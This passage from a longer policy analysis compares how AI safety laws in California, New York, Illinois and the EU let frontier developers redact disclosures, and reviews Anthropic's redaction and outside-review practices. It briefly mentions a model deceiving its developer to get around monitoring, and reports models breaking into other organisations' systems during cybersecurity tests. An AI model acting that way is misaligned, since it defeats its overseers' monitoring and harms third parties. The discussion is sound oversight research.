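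An invented example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices plan work with a dangerous pathogen, and describes the test on one page of an internal report. The page contains:

- the result, which is that novices completed 40% of the planning tasks with the model and 25% without it
- the scoring method, which is new and cheap, and which a rival could copy from a short description
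- the prompts that got the model to help.

A careful developer would publish the result and withhold the scoring method from competitors and the prompts from almost everyone, rather than make an overbroad claim to withhold the whole page.

### The rules side by side

The three American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European column combines the AI Act, which is binding, with a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

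| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Same as California | For the public version: commercial sensitivity and the effectiveness of safeguards. For the regulator's version of a model report: national security law only |
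| Published justification | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason allows | Same as California | Same as California | The code asks for none |
| Unredacted text | Developer keeps it for five years, with no stated duty to hand it over | Same, but a state office may make rules on sending it frameworks | Developer keeps it for five years and shows it to a yearly auditor | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office |
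| Who may contest a redaction | No set procedure; the attorney general can sue over a non-compliant document | Same as California | The auditor can report a breach; the attorney general can sue | No set procedure for the public version; the Commission can demand information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
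| Incident reports exempt from public-records law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |

For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the law's wording suggests that a document with ten unjustified redactions would count as one violation.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model. The developer may redact these documents where "necessary" on one of the grounds listed in the bill. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

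If the developer redacts the whole invented page, the public should still learn that a passage about a biological test is missing, and whether the developer removed it for commercial or safety reasons. Readers of OpenAI's GPT-4 report learned less than this. But the exception is somewhat circular, because a developer can claim that explaining the redaction would reveal the secret, and outsiders can't test that claim any better than the original one.

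The developer may not need to redact anything, because the transparency report only has to contain *summaries* of the risk assessments and their results. A developer could summarise the invented page as "the model gave novices some help with planning tasks" and leave out the scoring method and the actual percentages. It would not have to describe or justify those omissions to the public, because the redaction clause only covers text that the developer chose to put in the document. If visible redactions reduce trust in a developer more than omissions do, the law lets it omit the details instead.

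No state official automatically receives the page. The Office of Emergency Services gets a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. A test of how much a model helps outside novices probably wouldn't be covered, and even if it were, the office would see only a summary. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply. Attorneys general also have general powers to demand documents during an investigation, and the text should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the attorney general would need a reason to investigate, and nobody outside the company would have read the page.

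Two other parts of the law might provide that reason. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer would risk violating it by writing that a redacted page contained only dangerous prompts when the page also contained an alarming result. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which gives developers considerable leeway in borderline cases.

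The other is protection for employees. A developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a suspected violation of the law. A covered employee who had read the invented page and thought the redaction unnecessary could report it, but this protection doesn't extend to telling a journalist. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, so other staff have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

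SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A developer could therefore help create its own lawful reason to disclose less by accepting strict confidentiality terms in a federal contract.

The law does not require developers to review old redactions. After five years, a developer may destroy the unredacted text, while the published version stays redacted indefinitely. If the developer does so, nobody could then establish whether the redactions were justified.

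### New York

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The governor signed the original in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

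The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has a redaction clause that matches California's almost word for word. The earlier version gave the attorney general a right to see unredacted text, but the amended one does not. The maximum civil penalty also fell to $3 million, from $30 million in an earlier version described by the National Law Review.

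The earlier version also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. The amended list has no privacy ground, so a developer that wants to remove someone's personal details must cite another law that forbids publishing them. This could be a problem for incident reports like Anthropic's, in which one of the affected people was involved only because they appeared in a database.

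In some respects New York now requires more than California. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, so a vague paragraph is a little harder to defend in New York. But New York's wording applies to frameworks, not to the summaries in transparency reports, where the invented page would most likely belong.

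New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and the law lists sending safety frameworks to the office as one example. In principle, the office could use this power to ask for the invented page. But the law doesn't specify whether developers would have to send unredacted frameworks, and a developer would surely argue that an office can't use a regulation to remove a permission to redact that the legislature wrote into the statute. The office could respond that the permission covers published documents, not copies sent confidentially to a regulator.

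Until the office makes such a rule, no one outside the company is guaranteed to read the invented page under New York law. There may also be fewer ways for the page to reach outsiders than in California, because the amended RAISE Act has no section of its own protecting employees who report violations.

### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Another law firm, Akerman, considers the audit an attempt to provide a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, which it says California and New York lack.

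The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, explicitly including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes and remove nothing. These conditions are sensible for the prompts on the invented page, but an auditor who can't take notes may find it hard to document an objection.

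The auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the redaction clause, and so must consider whether the redactions were necessary. The auditor must also describe any material breach and recommend improvements. For the invented page, a competent auditor could report that the developer had good grounds to withhold the prompts and the scoring method but not the result.

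That report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish it "with appropriate redactions" and send the same redacted copy to the state. If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks to see the report, the developer must grant access, but again with redactions. The developer couldn't lawfully remove the auditor's bare conclusion that a redaction was unjustified, since no permitted ground covers it, but it could remove the details the attorney general would need to judge who was right. The next year's auditor would assess whether those redactions were proper.

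The law also exempts any *unredacted* audit report that the state holds from public-records requests, even though the audit provisions do not require developers to supply one. The drafters may have been thinking of copies that the attorney general obtains in an investigation.

The law forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, and any link between the auditor's pay and the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can presumably choose a different one the next year. The auditor also can't see what the developer left out of its published documents, unless the auditor decides that the underlying test records are reasonably necessary to check compliance. A good auditor would probably ask for those records, because it would be hard to tell whether a summary was fair without them.

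### The European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, that authorities obtain while applying the Act. It limits what regulators may do with information they already have, but doesn't permit developers to withhold information from them. Recital 167, which explains the article's purpose, lists trade secrets alongside the effective implementation of the Act and doesn't rank one above the other.

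Oxford Law Blogs (2025) sharply criticized the article, arguing that the words "strictly necessary" set a high threshold for regulators, whereas a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. In the article, those words limit which data an authority may request. A reluctant company can still dispute whether the regulator strictly needs the scoring method on the invented page. But the criticism dates from July 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it was a prediction about how companies would behave.

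The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) avoids much of this argument for developers that sign it. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the groups that drafted its safety chapter. Signatories agree to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks. They also agree to give it a report on each model that poses systemic risk, with only the redactions that national security laws require.

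The public is in a weaker position. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to mark what they removed.

So the AI Office would normally see any parts of the invented page included in the model report it receives, including the prompts. A European citizen might see a sentence about the result, or nothing. This is a form of tiered disclosure, in which each audience gets a different version, and it directly addresses overbroad claims that withhold information from an audience that could safely see it. It also means that a company based in San Francisco can be required to give the Commission a page that California doesn't require.

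How much this helps the public depends on the AI Office's competence and willingness to act. The public can't observe either very well, because Article 78 requires the office to keep what it reads confidential. An official who thinks a developer's summary is misleading can raise this with the developer, but can't simply publish the page it summarizes.

Developers don't have to sign the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require information from both signatories and non-signatories, and to fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers. With non-signatories, however, the Commission first has to know what information to request.

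### Hattingh's objection to the state laws

Hattingh wrote about these problems in September 2025, when California's law and its counterparts in New York, Michigan and Illinois were still bills. He objected mainly that none of the bills included a way to test a trade-secret claim, so in practice the law would presume every redaction valid. He worried that a company might redact information that only arguably qualified as a trade secret. He also worried that a company could comply fully with the law while redacting a genuine trade secret that the public needed in order to understand a catastrophic risk.

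His description is still largely correct for the laws as passed, though not in every detail:

- He wrote that developers could redact whatever they considered necessary. The enacted laws allow redactions that "are necessary", which is an objective standard. A court could therefore reject a developer's view, but nobody has a defined procedure for getting the question to court.
- He wrote that the attorney general could request the unredacted text in every state except California. None of the three enacted laws gives the attorney general such a right. On this point the final laws are weaker than the bills.
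- He doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge redactions. Illinois kept the audit, and made the auditor's access to unredacted text explicit. It still gives the auditor a broad job in which redactions are one item among many.
- He found no rules on what counts as a sufficient justification for a redaction, and there are still none.

The bill he described appears to be the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which is not the bill that became law.

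Hattingh proposes two remedies. The first would bar developers from redacting information as a trade secret when the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. Lawmakers could add specific rules to this general one, for example that model weights always stay exempt.

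His other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer submits its redactions to the attorney general with a justification.
2. The attorney general evaluates them, either always or at the office's discretion.
3. If the attorney general disagrees, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest other ways to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes a revised document.

Under these rules, the developer in the invented example would have to publish the result. It would also have to publish some description of its scoring method if readers couldn't otherwise tell whether 40% was alarming, even if the description helped rivals. The hearing might produce a compromise, such as an independent expert's statement that the method was sound. The prompts would stay secret to protect public safety.

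Both ideas have precedent. Hattingh points out that California's Public Resources Code already excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and that firms commonly have to defend secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals. A proposed federal law on AI liability would have offered developers legal protection in return for disclosure and allowed trade-secret redactions only if they were unrelated to safety.

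If lawmakers adopt only the public-interest limit, a developer could still hide its scoring method by claiming that publishing it would endanger the public, because the limit applies only to trade secrets. The claim might even lead some readers to believe the model is more dangerous. Only someone who reads the unredacted page can catch this. Hattingh accepts that the limit might not change much of what companies redact unless there is a way to contest their decisions, but he still considers it the more important of the two proposals because of its effect on later lawmakers.

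The objections to the procedure are mostly practical. An attorney general's office would need staff who understand biological testing and machine learning. It would also hold the most hazardous passages from every developer in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. Reading the text at the developer's premises, as Illinois allows auditors to do, would reduce that risk. Having to defend every redaction might also encourage developers to write vaguer documents, since the laws require only summaries. Hattingh argues that his proposal wouldn't be burdensome, partly because developers can choose what goes into a document, but this also makes the proposal easier to evade.

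### Why promises of secrecy can bind later lawmakers

Hattingh argues that a legislature that starts with generous secrecy rules may find it hard to tighten them later if developers abuse them. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause prevents the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, so a law that forces publication may amount to a taking. The outcome depends largely on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

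The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to register them for sale. The answer depended on when it had done so:

- Between 1972 and 1978, federal law promised to keep data confidential if the company marked them as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so disclosing those data could be a taking.
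- From 1978, the law allowed the agency to disclose health and safety data. A company that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for registration, so disclosure was not a taking.

The Court vacated a lower court's order blocking the disclosure rules because Monsanto could claim compensation from the government afterwards. Hattingh therefore overstates the outcome in writing that the Court struck down part of the law. Under this ruling, a state might keep the power to require disclosure of a secret but have to compensate its owner. That compensation may be large if the owner is one of the world's most valuable companies.

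The First Circuit went further in 2002. A Massachusetts law let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products when doing so could reduce public health risks. The court held that the law took Philip Morris's property, although nobody had explicitly promised the company secrecy. In Hattingh's account, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of secrecy from the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies withhold their ingredients.

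This is why he worries about the first generation of AI laws. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it allow developers to redact trade secrets, however important the information is to public safety. A developer could later tell a court that it had invested billions of dollars in reliance on that rule. The longer nobody contests the redactions, the more secrecy would look like a tradition.

The argument is plausible, but a future legislature would have some answers to it. The First Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. The state laws permit redactions in particular documents and don't promise that the rules will never change. In *Monsanto*, the companies that submitted data after the law changed lost. A legislature that tightened the rules in 2029 could apply them only to documents written from then on, which would put developers in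 much the same position as those companies. The difficulty would remain if the developer invented its scoring method in 2026 and still used it in 2029, because a new report would expose a secret from the earlier period.

States could also offer something in exchange for disclosure, as the federal government did with pesticide registration. Hattingh suggests a registration, legal protection or, arguably, participation in a market. New York and Illinois have created a possible basis for this, because both forbid large developers to operate frontier models in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement now covers little beyond ownership, addresses and contacts, but a later legislature could require more. However, the Supreme Court limited this approach in a 2015 case about raisins, where it refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special government benefit.

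Elon Musk's company xAI has made the takings argument in court against AB 2013, California's law on training data. The law required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data by January 2026, and unlike SB 53 it has no clause allowing them to redact trade secrets. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, finding that xAI had not shown that the law would force it to reveal a trade secret.

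A refusal of that kind suggests that a developer has to identify its secrets fairly specifically before a court will protect them from disclosure, though it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Under SB 53, a developer can redact first and give a short description, so the same company may face a higher standard to challenge one California disclosure law than to use the exemption in another.

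### When the government holds the information

In California, New York and Illinois, public-records laws don't cover reports of critical safety incidents or developers' assessments of risk from internal use. Citizens and journalists can often request government records, but these exemptions mostly keep them from obtaining the AI safety information that developers send to those states.

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits. The legislature found that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Its finding doesn't mention trade secrets. These risks are a good reason to withhold parts of some reports, but the exemption covers every report in full, including one about an incident that ended years ago and whose cause the developer has fixed. By the standard applied to developers here, the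 state's own confidentiality claim is overbroad because it covers too much information for too long.

Officials can share incident reports with lawmakers or other agencies. California and Illinois require them to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security first, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion. The public will get annual summaries of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If only a few incidents occur in a year, officials may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company was involved.

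There may well be few reports to combine. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests even though they would probably fall outside this definition.

If California sends a report to the federal government, the Freedom of Information Act governs requests for the federal copy. The Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If a company had been required to submit the information, many courts for decades let an agency withhold it only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

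The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association opposed the request. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is required. Three of the nine justices would also have required some genuine harm to the owner's interests.

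This protects more than trade secrets. The result on the invented page would probably not count as a trade secret, because rivals gain little from knowing that a model helped novices with 40% of the tasks. But if an agency had promised to keep such results private, the developer's own record of always doing so could help the result qualify as confidential commercial information.

Agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Since 2016, they have also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects before withholding a record. Lower courts have disagreed over whether this restores something like the old competitive harm test. The EU's public access rules also protect commercial interests, but on paper they favour requesters more, because an institution must still disclose a document if there is an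 overriding public interest in doing so. This is close to the limit that Hattingh wants American states to adopt, though the requester has to persuade the institution that holds the document.

### The limited opportunity to test the rules

These laws have had little time to produce disputes. As of October 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for about two months. California's attorney general has been able to bring cases since January. Inquiries may stay confidential, so a lack of known lawsuits would be weak evidence that developers had redacted properly.

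The members of Congress who asked for Anthropic's incident logs had none of these powers, because individual members can't compel a company to answer. New York's and Illinois's laws won't give state legislators a right to read redacted pages either, even once they take effect.

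## What developers' published documents show about redaction

With so little enforcement to learn from, the best evidence of how developers use confidentiality is in the documents they publish. Some gaps in these documents are marked. Readers can find the unmarked ones only by comparing a document with a list of what it could have contained.

### Thirteen companies and a checklist

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) contains one such list. The index is the third edition of a project that scores the developers of general-purpose AI models out of 100.

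Each indicator in the index describes one thing a company could publish, with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, its abilities, risks and safeguards, and its use and effects on society. Of the 34 indicators about resources, 12 concern how the company acquired its training data and nine concern computing power. Safety disclosures are therefore only part of what the index measures, and a company that is open about risks could still lose many points for secrecy about data.

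The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report on its practices, but six had no usable report (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), so the researchers collected public information about those companies. AI agents helped with the search, and a person reviewed everything they found. Companies could also clarify their practices and disclose more.

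| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average was 58 in 2024. Some companies did become much more secretive over the next year, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had never scored, including xAI. In 2024 every company also submitted its own report and could earn points by publishing something new for it.

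A fairer comparison uses the six companies that Wan and colleagues list as having falling scores. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, an average loss of 15.5. The newcomers therefore can't explain the whole decline, although the new indicators might explain some of it. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell furthest in rank. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta went from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-to-last.

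Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. They disclosed more about tests of abilities and risks, but often didn't describe the methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a model's score partly measures memory. Memorisation can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the test is a biology exam, or safer if it is a safety test. Publishing the degree of overlap seems unlikely to help a terrorist and would reveal little to a rival.

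### What a low score leaves open

A disclosure index can show that information is missing, but not whether the company was right to withhold it. A company scores zero on an item whether the missing information is a real trade secret, an embarrassing fact that it calls a trade secret, or a figure it never collected. The score also doesn't show whether the company refused to answer or didn't make the effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the project scored considerably higher, which suggests that effort explains a good deal of the difference in scores.

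Still, the scores can weaken some excuses for withholding information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took about 6 × 10^23 computing operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. The company may have had a good reason, such as wanting to hide a new model's size from rivals, but it can't easily argue that such figures are always too sensitive to publish.

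Comparing close competitors is another way to test a confidentiality claim. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and others besides. The exceptions concerned rewards for reporting faults in AI systems and rules on keeping and deleting data. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers and face the same thieves. If Anthropic can publish an item without obvious harm, OpenAI needs a more specific reason than competition or safety in general for withholding its own version. It could have one, since two companies can have different secrets in the same area.

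IBM's score is weaker evidence because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than the public does, and because it may have fewer methods that OpenAI or Google would want to copy. Still, IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, which shows that a company can publish that information and stay in business.

The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, most of their silence is an overbroad default, and nobody at the companies may have weighed the reasons for withholding each item. Companies that had signed the European code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies.

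For xAI, Meta, Google and OpenAI, unmarked omissions matter more than marked ones. Anthropic's risk reports are unusual because readers can see where passages are missing from the public text. When Anthropic introduced these reports, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with a model. A company that never publishes its reasoning has no passages to redact, so counting redactions would make the company that publishes the most look the most secretive. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which withheld whole subjects in a single sentence, would appear to withhold almost nothing.

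### How Anthropic marks what it removes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to minimizing redactions in both the public version of a risk report and the version that ordinary employees see. Anthropic added the duty to disclose each redaction in July 2026, and said that its previous risk report already met the standard.

In the main text, Anthropic promises to disclose "the existence of each redaction", but the list of changes at the end describes a duty to disclose "at a high level" that the company has made redactions. One sentence in an introduction would satisfy only the second wording. Anthropic also aims to justify each redaction briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. Neither wording requires it to report how many passages it removed, how long they were or which reason applied to each.

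The February 2026 report contains an example of a marked redaction. Its table of contents lists nine appendices, with the title of the seventh replaced by "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can tell that the appendix exists and that its subject is secret, but not how long it is. The next appendix starts on the same page of the public version, so a redacted paragraph would look the same as a redacted 30-page study. The redacted appendix sits between one on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, which may hint at its subject.

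The same list has an unmarked gap in the section on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, where the numbering skips from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. Most likely, somebody deleted or merged a heading while editing and forgot to renumber the rest. If Anthropic's statement about its earlier report refers to this one, as it seems to, the missing number can't be a hidden redaction, but readers have to trust the company on this. This trivial example shows why consistent marking is useful. Once a company marks every cut, readers can treat an unmarked gap as a mistake.

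By August the report had grown to 186 pages, from a little over 100 in February, according to SiliconANGLE. The list of contents published by Anthropic includes a section on changes to the redaction rules and another on "important limitations" of the company's internal monitoring. However, the blog rud.is reported that Anthropic had left certain weaknesses in that monitoring out of the public version. Readers are likely to assume that a list of limitations is complete unless it says otherwise, so an unmarked cut there would do more harm than one in a section where they expect information to be withheld.

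Omissions are also harder to hide in a risk report than in a system card, because Anthropic's policy specifies what a risk report must contain. For each model covered, Anthropic must give its test results, the safeguards in place and its view of the remaining risk. Readers can check the report against that list, much as Wan and colleagues checked companies against their own indicators.

However, the checklist covers only subjects that the policy includes. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories. It also removed its references to cyber operations, an ability it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these changes in the new text. Months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.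 It reported those incidents separately, so it didn't conceal them, but a developer can omit a whole subject from its risk reports by changing the policy, without redacting anything.

Timing can also create omissions. Since July, Anthropic's risk reports have only had to cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report used 15 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at thezvi that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Anthropic said that last-minute changes made it hard to produce a thorough report, which is plausible. The report discloses the date, so readers at least know what period it leaves out.

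### Who inside the company sees the full text

Until July, all employees with ordinary clearance received the unredacted report. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information may be both material to assessing risk and too sensitive to share across a growing company.

This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it reduces the number of employees who can object that the public version hides too much. It also confirms that some of the most sensitive passages are important to the conclusions, so readers can no longer assume that the redactions cover only commercial details.

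Employees who object have some protection. Under the policy, they can report suspected violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The policy also prohibits contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. However, an employee can hardly argue in public that a redaction is too broad without describing what it covers.

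In an April 2026 document on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised wider access to the redacted text for an internal team that stress-tests the company's arguments, for technical employees more broadly, and for some outside reviewers. It said it would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is the right question, but the public benefits only if it learns the answers.

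### Testing the trigger for outside review

The policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". The review would be a demanding test of an overbroad claim, because the reviewer's copy is redacted only where the law prohibits sharing the text or where sharing it would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic explicitly rules out withholding text from the reviewer merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it.

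The reviewer then has about 30 days to publish an assessment, which has to cover four points about the redactions:

- their general nature and scope
- whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

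None of this is guaranteed unless Anthropic meets both conditions. Outsiders can't easily prove that a report is significantly redacted, because the public version omits the evidence needed to judge its conclusions. A reviewer who has read both versions is best placed to decide whether it is, but the policy brings in that reviewer only after someone at the company or the trust has already made that decision.

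Under the rule, the company's executives, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so an executive who disagrees can't overrule the trust. But this safeguard adds little to the trust's power, because the trust can already request a review of any report, redacted or not.

The other condition is weaker because the policy doesn't list people who can independently declare a model highly capable. A model qualifies "if we conclude that it crosses" the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. The second option requires the rate of progress to roughly double. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in "effective" scale,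 which combines more computing power with better methods. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

Whether the threshold is crossed can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that progress used to be 9-fold a year, that a chip shortage would now reduce it to 3-fold, and that AI systems doing research bring it back up to 9-fold. The AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been without it, since a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains. But the overall rate is no faster than before. Under a clarification that Anthropic added in July, the threshold has not been crossed, so the company could redact heavily and wouldn't have to commission a review.

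Anthropic does this because it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may stay steady. It also admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. It introduced the current version in February, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Each change also moved the condition for a review, though there's no sign that Anthropic made the changes to avoid one.

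Applying a capability threshold requires judgement even when its definition does not change. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that an earlier, lower threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In its risk report the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research.

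*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company stated that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

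The difference could determine whether Anthropic needs a review, which is mandatory when a report covers highly capable models. On a literal reading of the July text, if no existing model has crossed the threshold, the next report may not cover any such model, and Anthropic could redact it significantly without a review even after telling investors that it had met the threshold. A more natural reading is that meeting the threshold and having highly capable models coincide, since the policy says the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of such models. Anthropic could clarify this by adding a sentence.

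Outsiders may also disagree about the date. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. That isn't necessarily the threshold for mandatory review, but it shows that a well-informed evaluator and a company can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold.

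Williams and Freund criticised the arrangement soon after Anthropic introduced it. They described the conditions for review as narrow and the bar for a highly capable model as very high, and concluded that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". They also report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The prospect of an outside review creates a similar but weaker incentive, since a review costs far less than a pause.

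The best defence of the trigger is that Anthropic has allowed outside review before the trigger required it. Outside evaluators read the private text of at least two sections of the August report, although Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met and the trust had requested nothing. The company describes outside review as an experiment because it has no established organisations or procedures, and a strict rule might have produced hurried reviews by unqualified people. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help to create such organisations by committing to work with them. Voluntary review is also least dependable when the company expects a bad result, which is when review would be most useful.

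### A redaction with two reasons

In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was unusually direct about a large redaction. METR had published a separate analysis of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and conceded that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify.

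McCandlish withheld exactly what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. OpenAI also cited competition and safety when it withheld details about GPT-4. But McCandlish identified what he was withholding, accepted that withholding it had a downside, and said that the company was still assessing the decision. The main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, also stayed public.

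The roadmap argument deserves some suspicion because it can justify withholding so much. Almost any technical advance would help a rival go faster, so a developer could use the argument to treat nearly every trade secret as a safety matter. The argument also gets stronger the more AI accelerates research, because publishing the cause becomes more dangerous. But the public then has a greater need to know whether the acceleration will continue, so redactions on this ground will tend to be heaviest where checking matters most.

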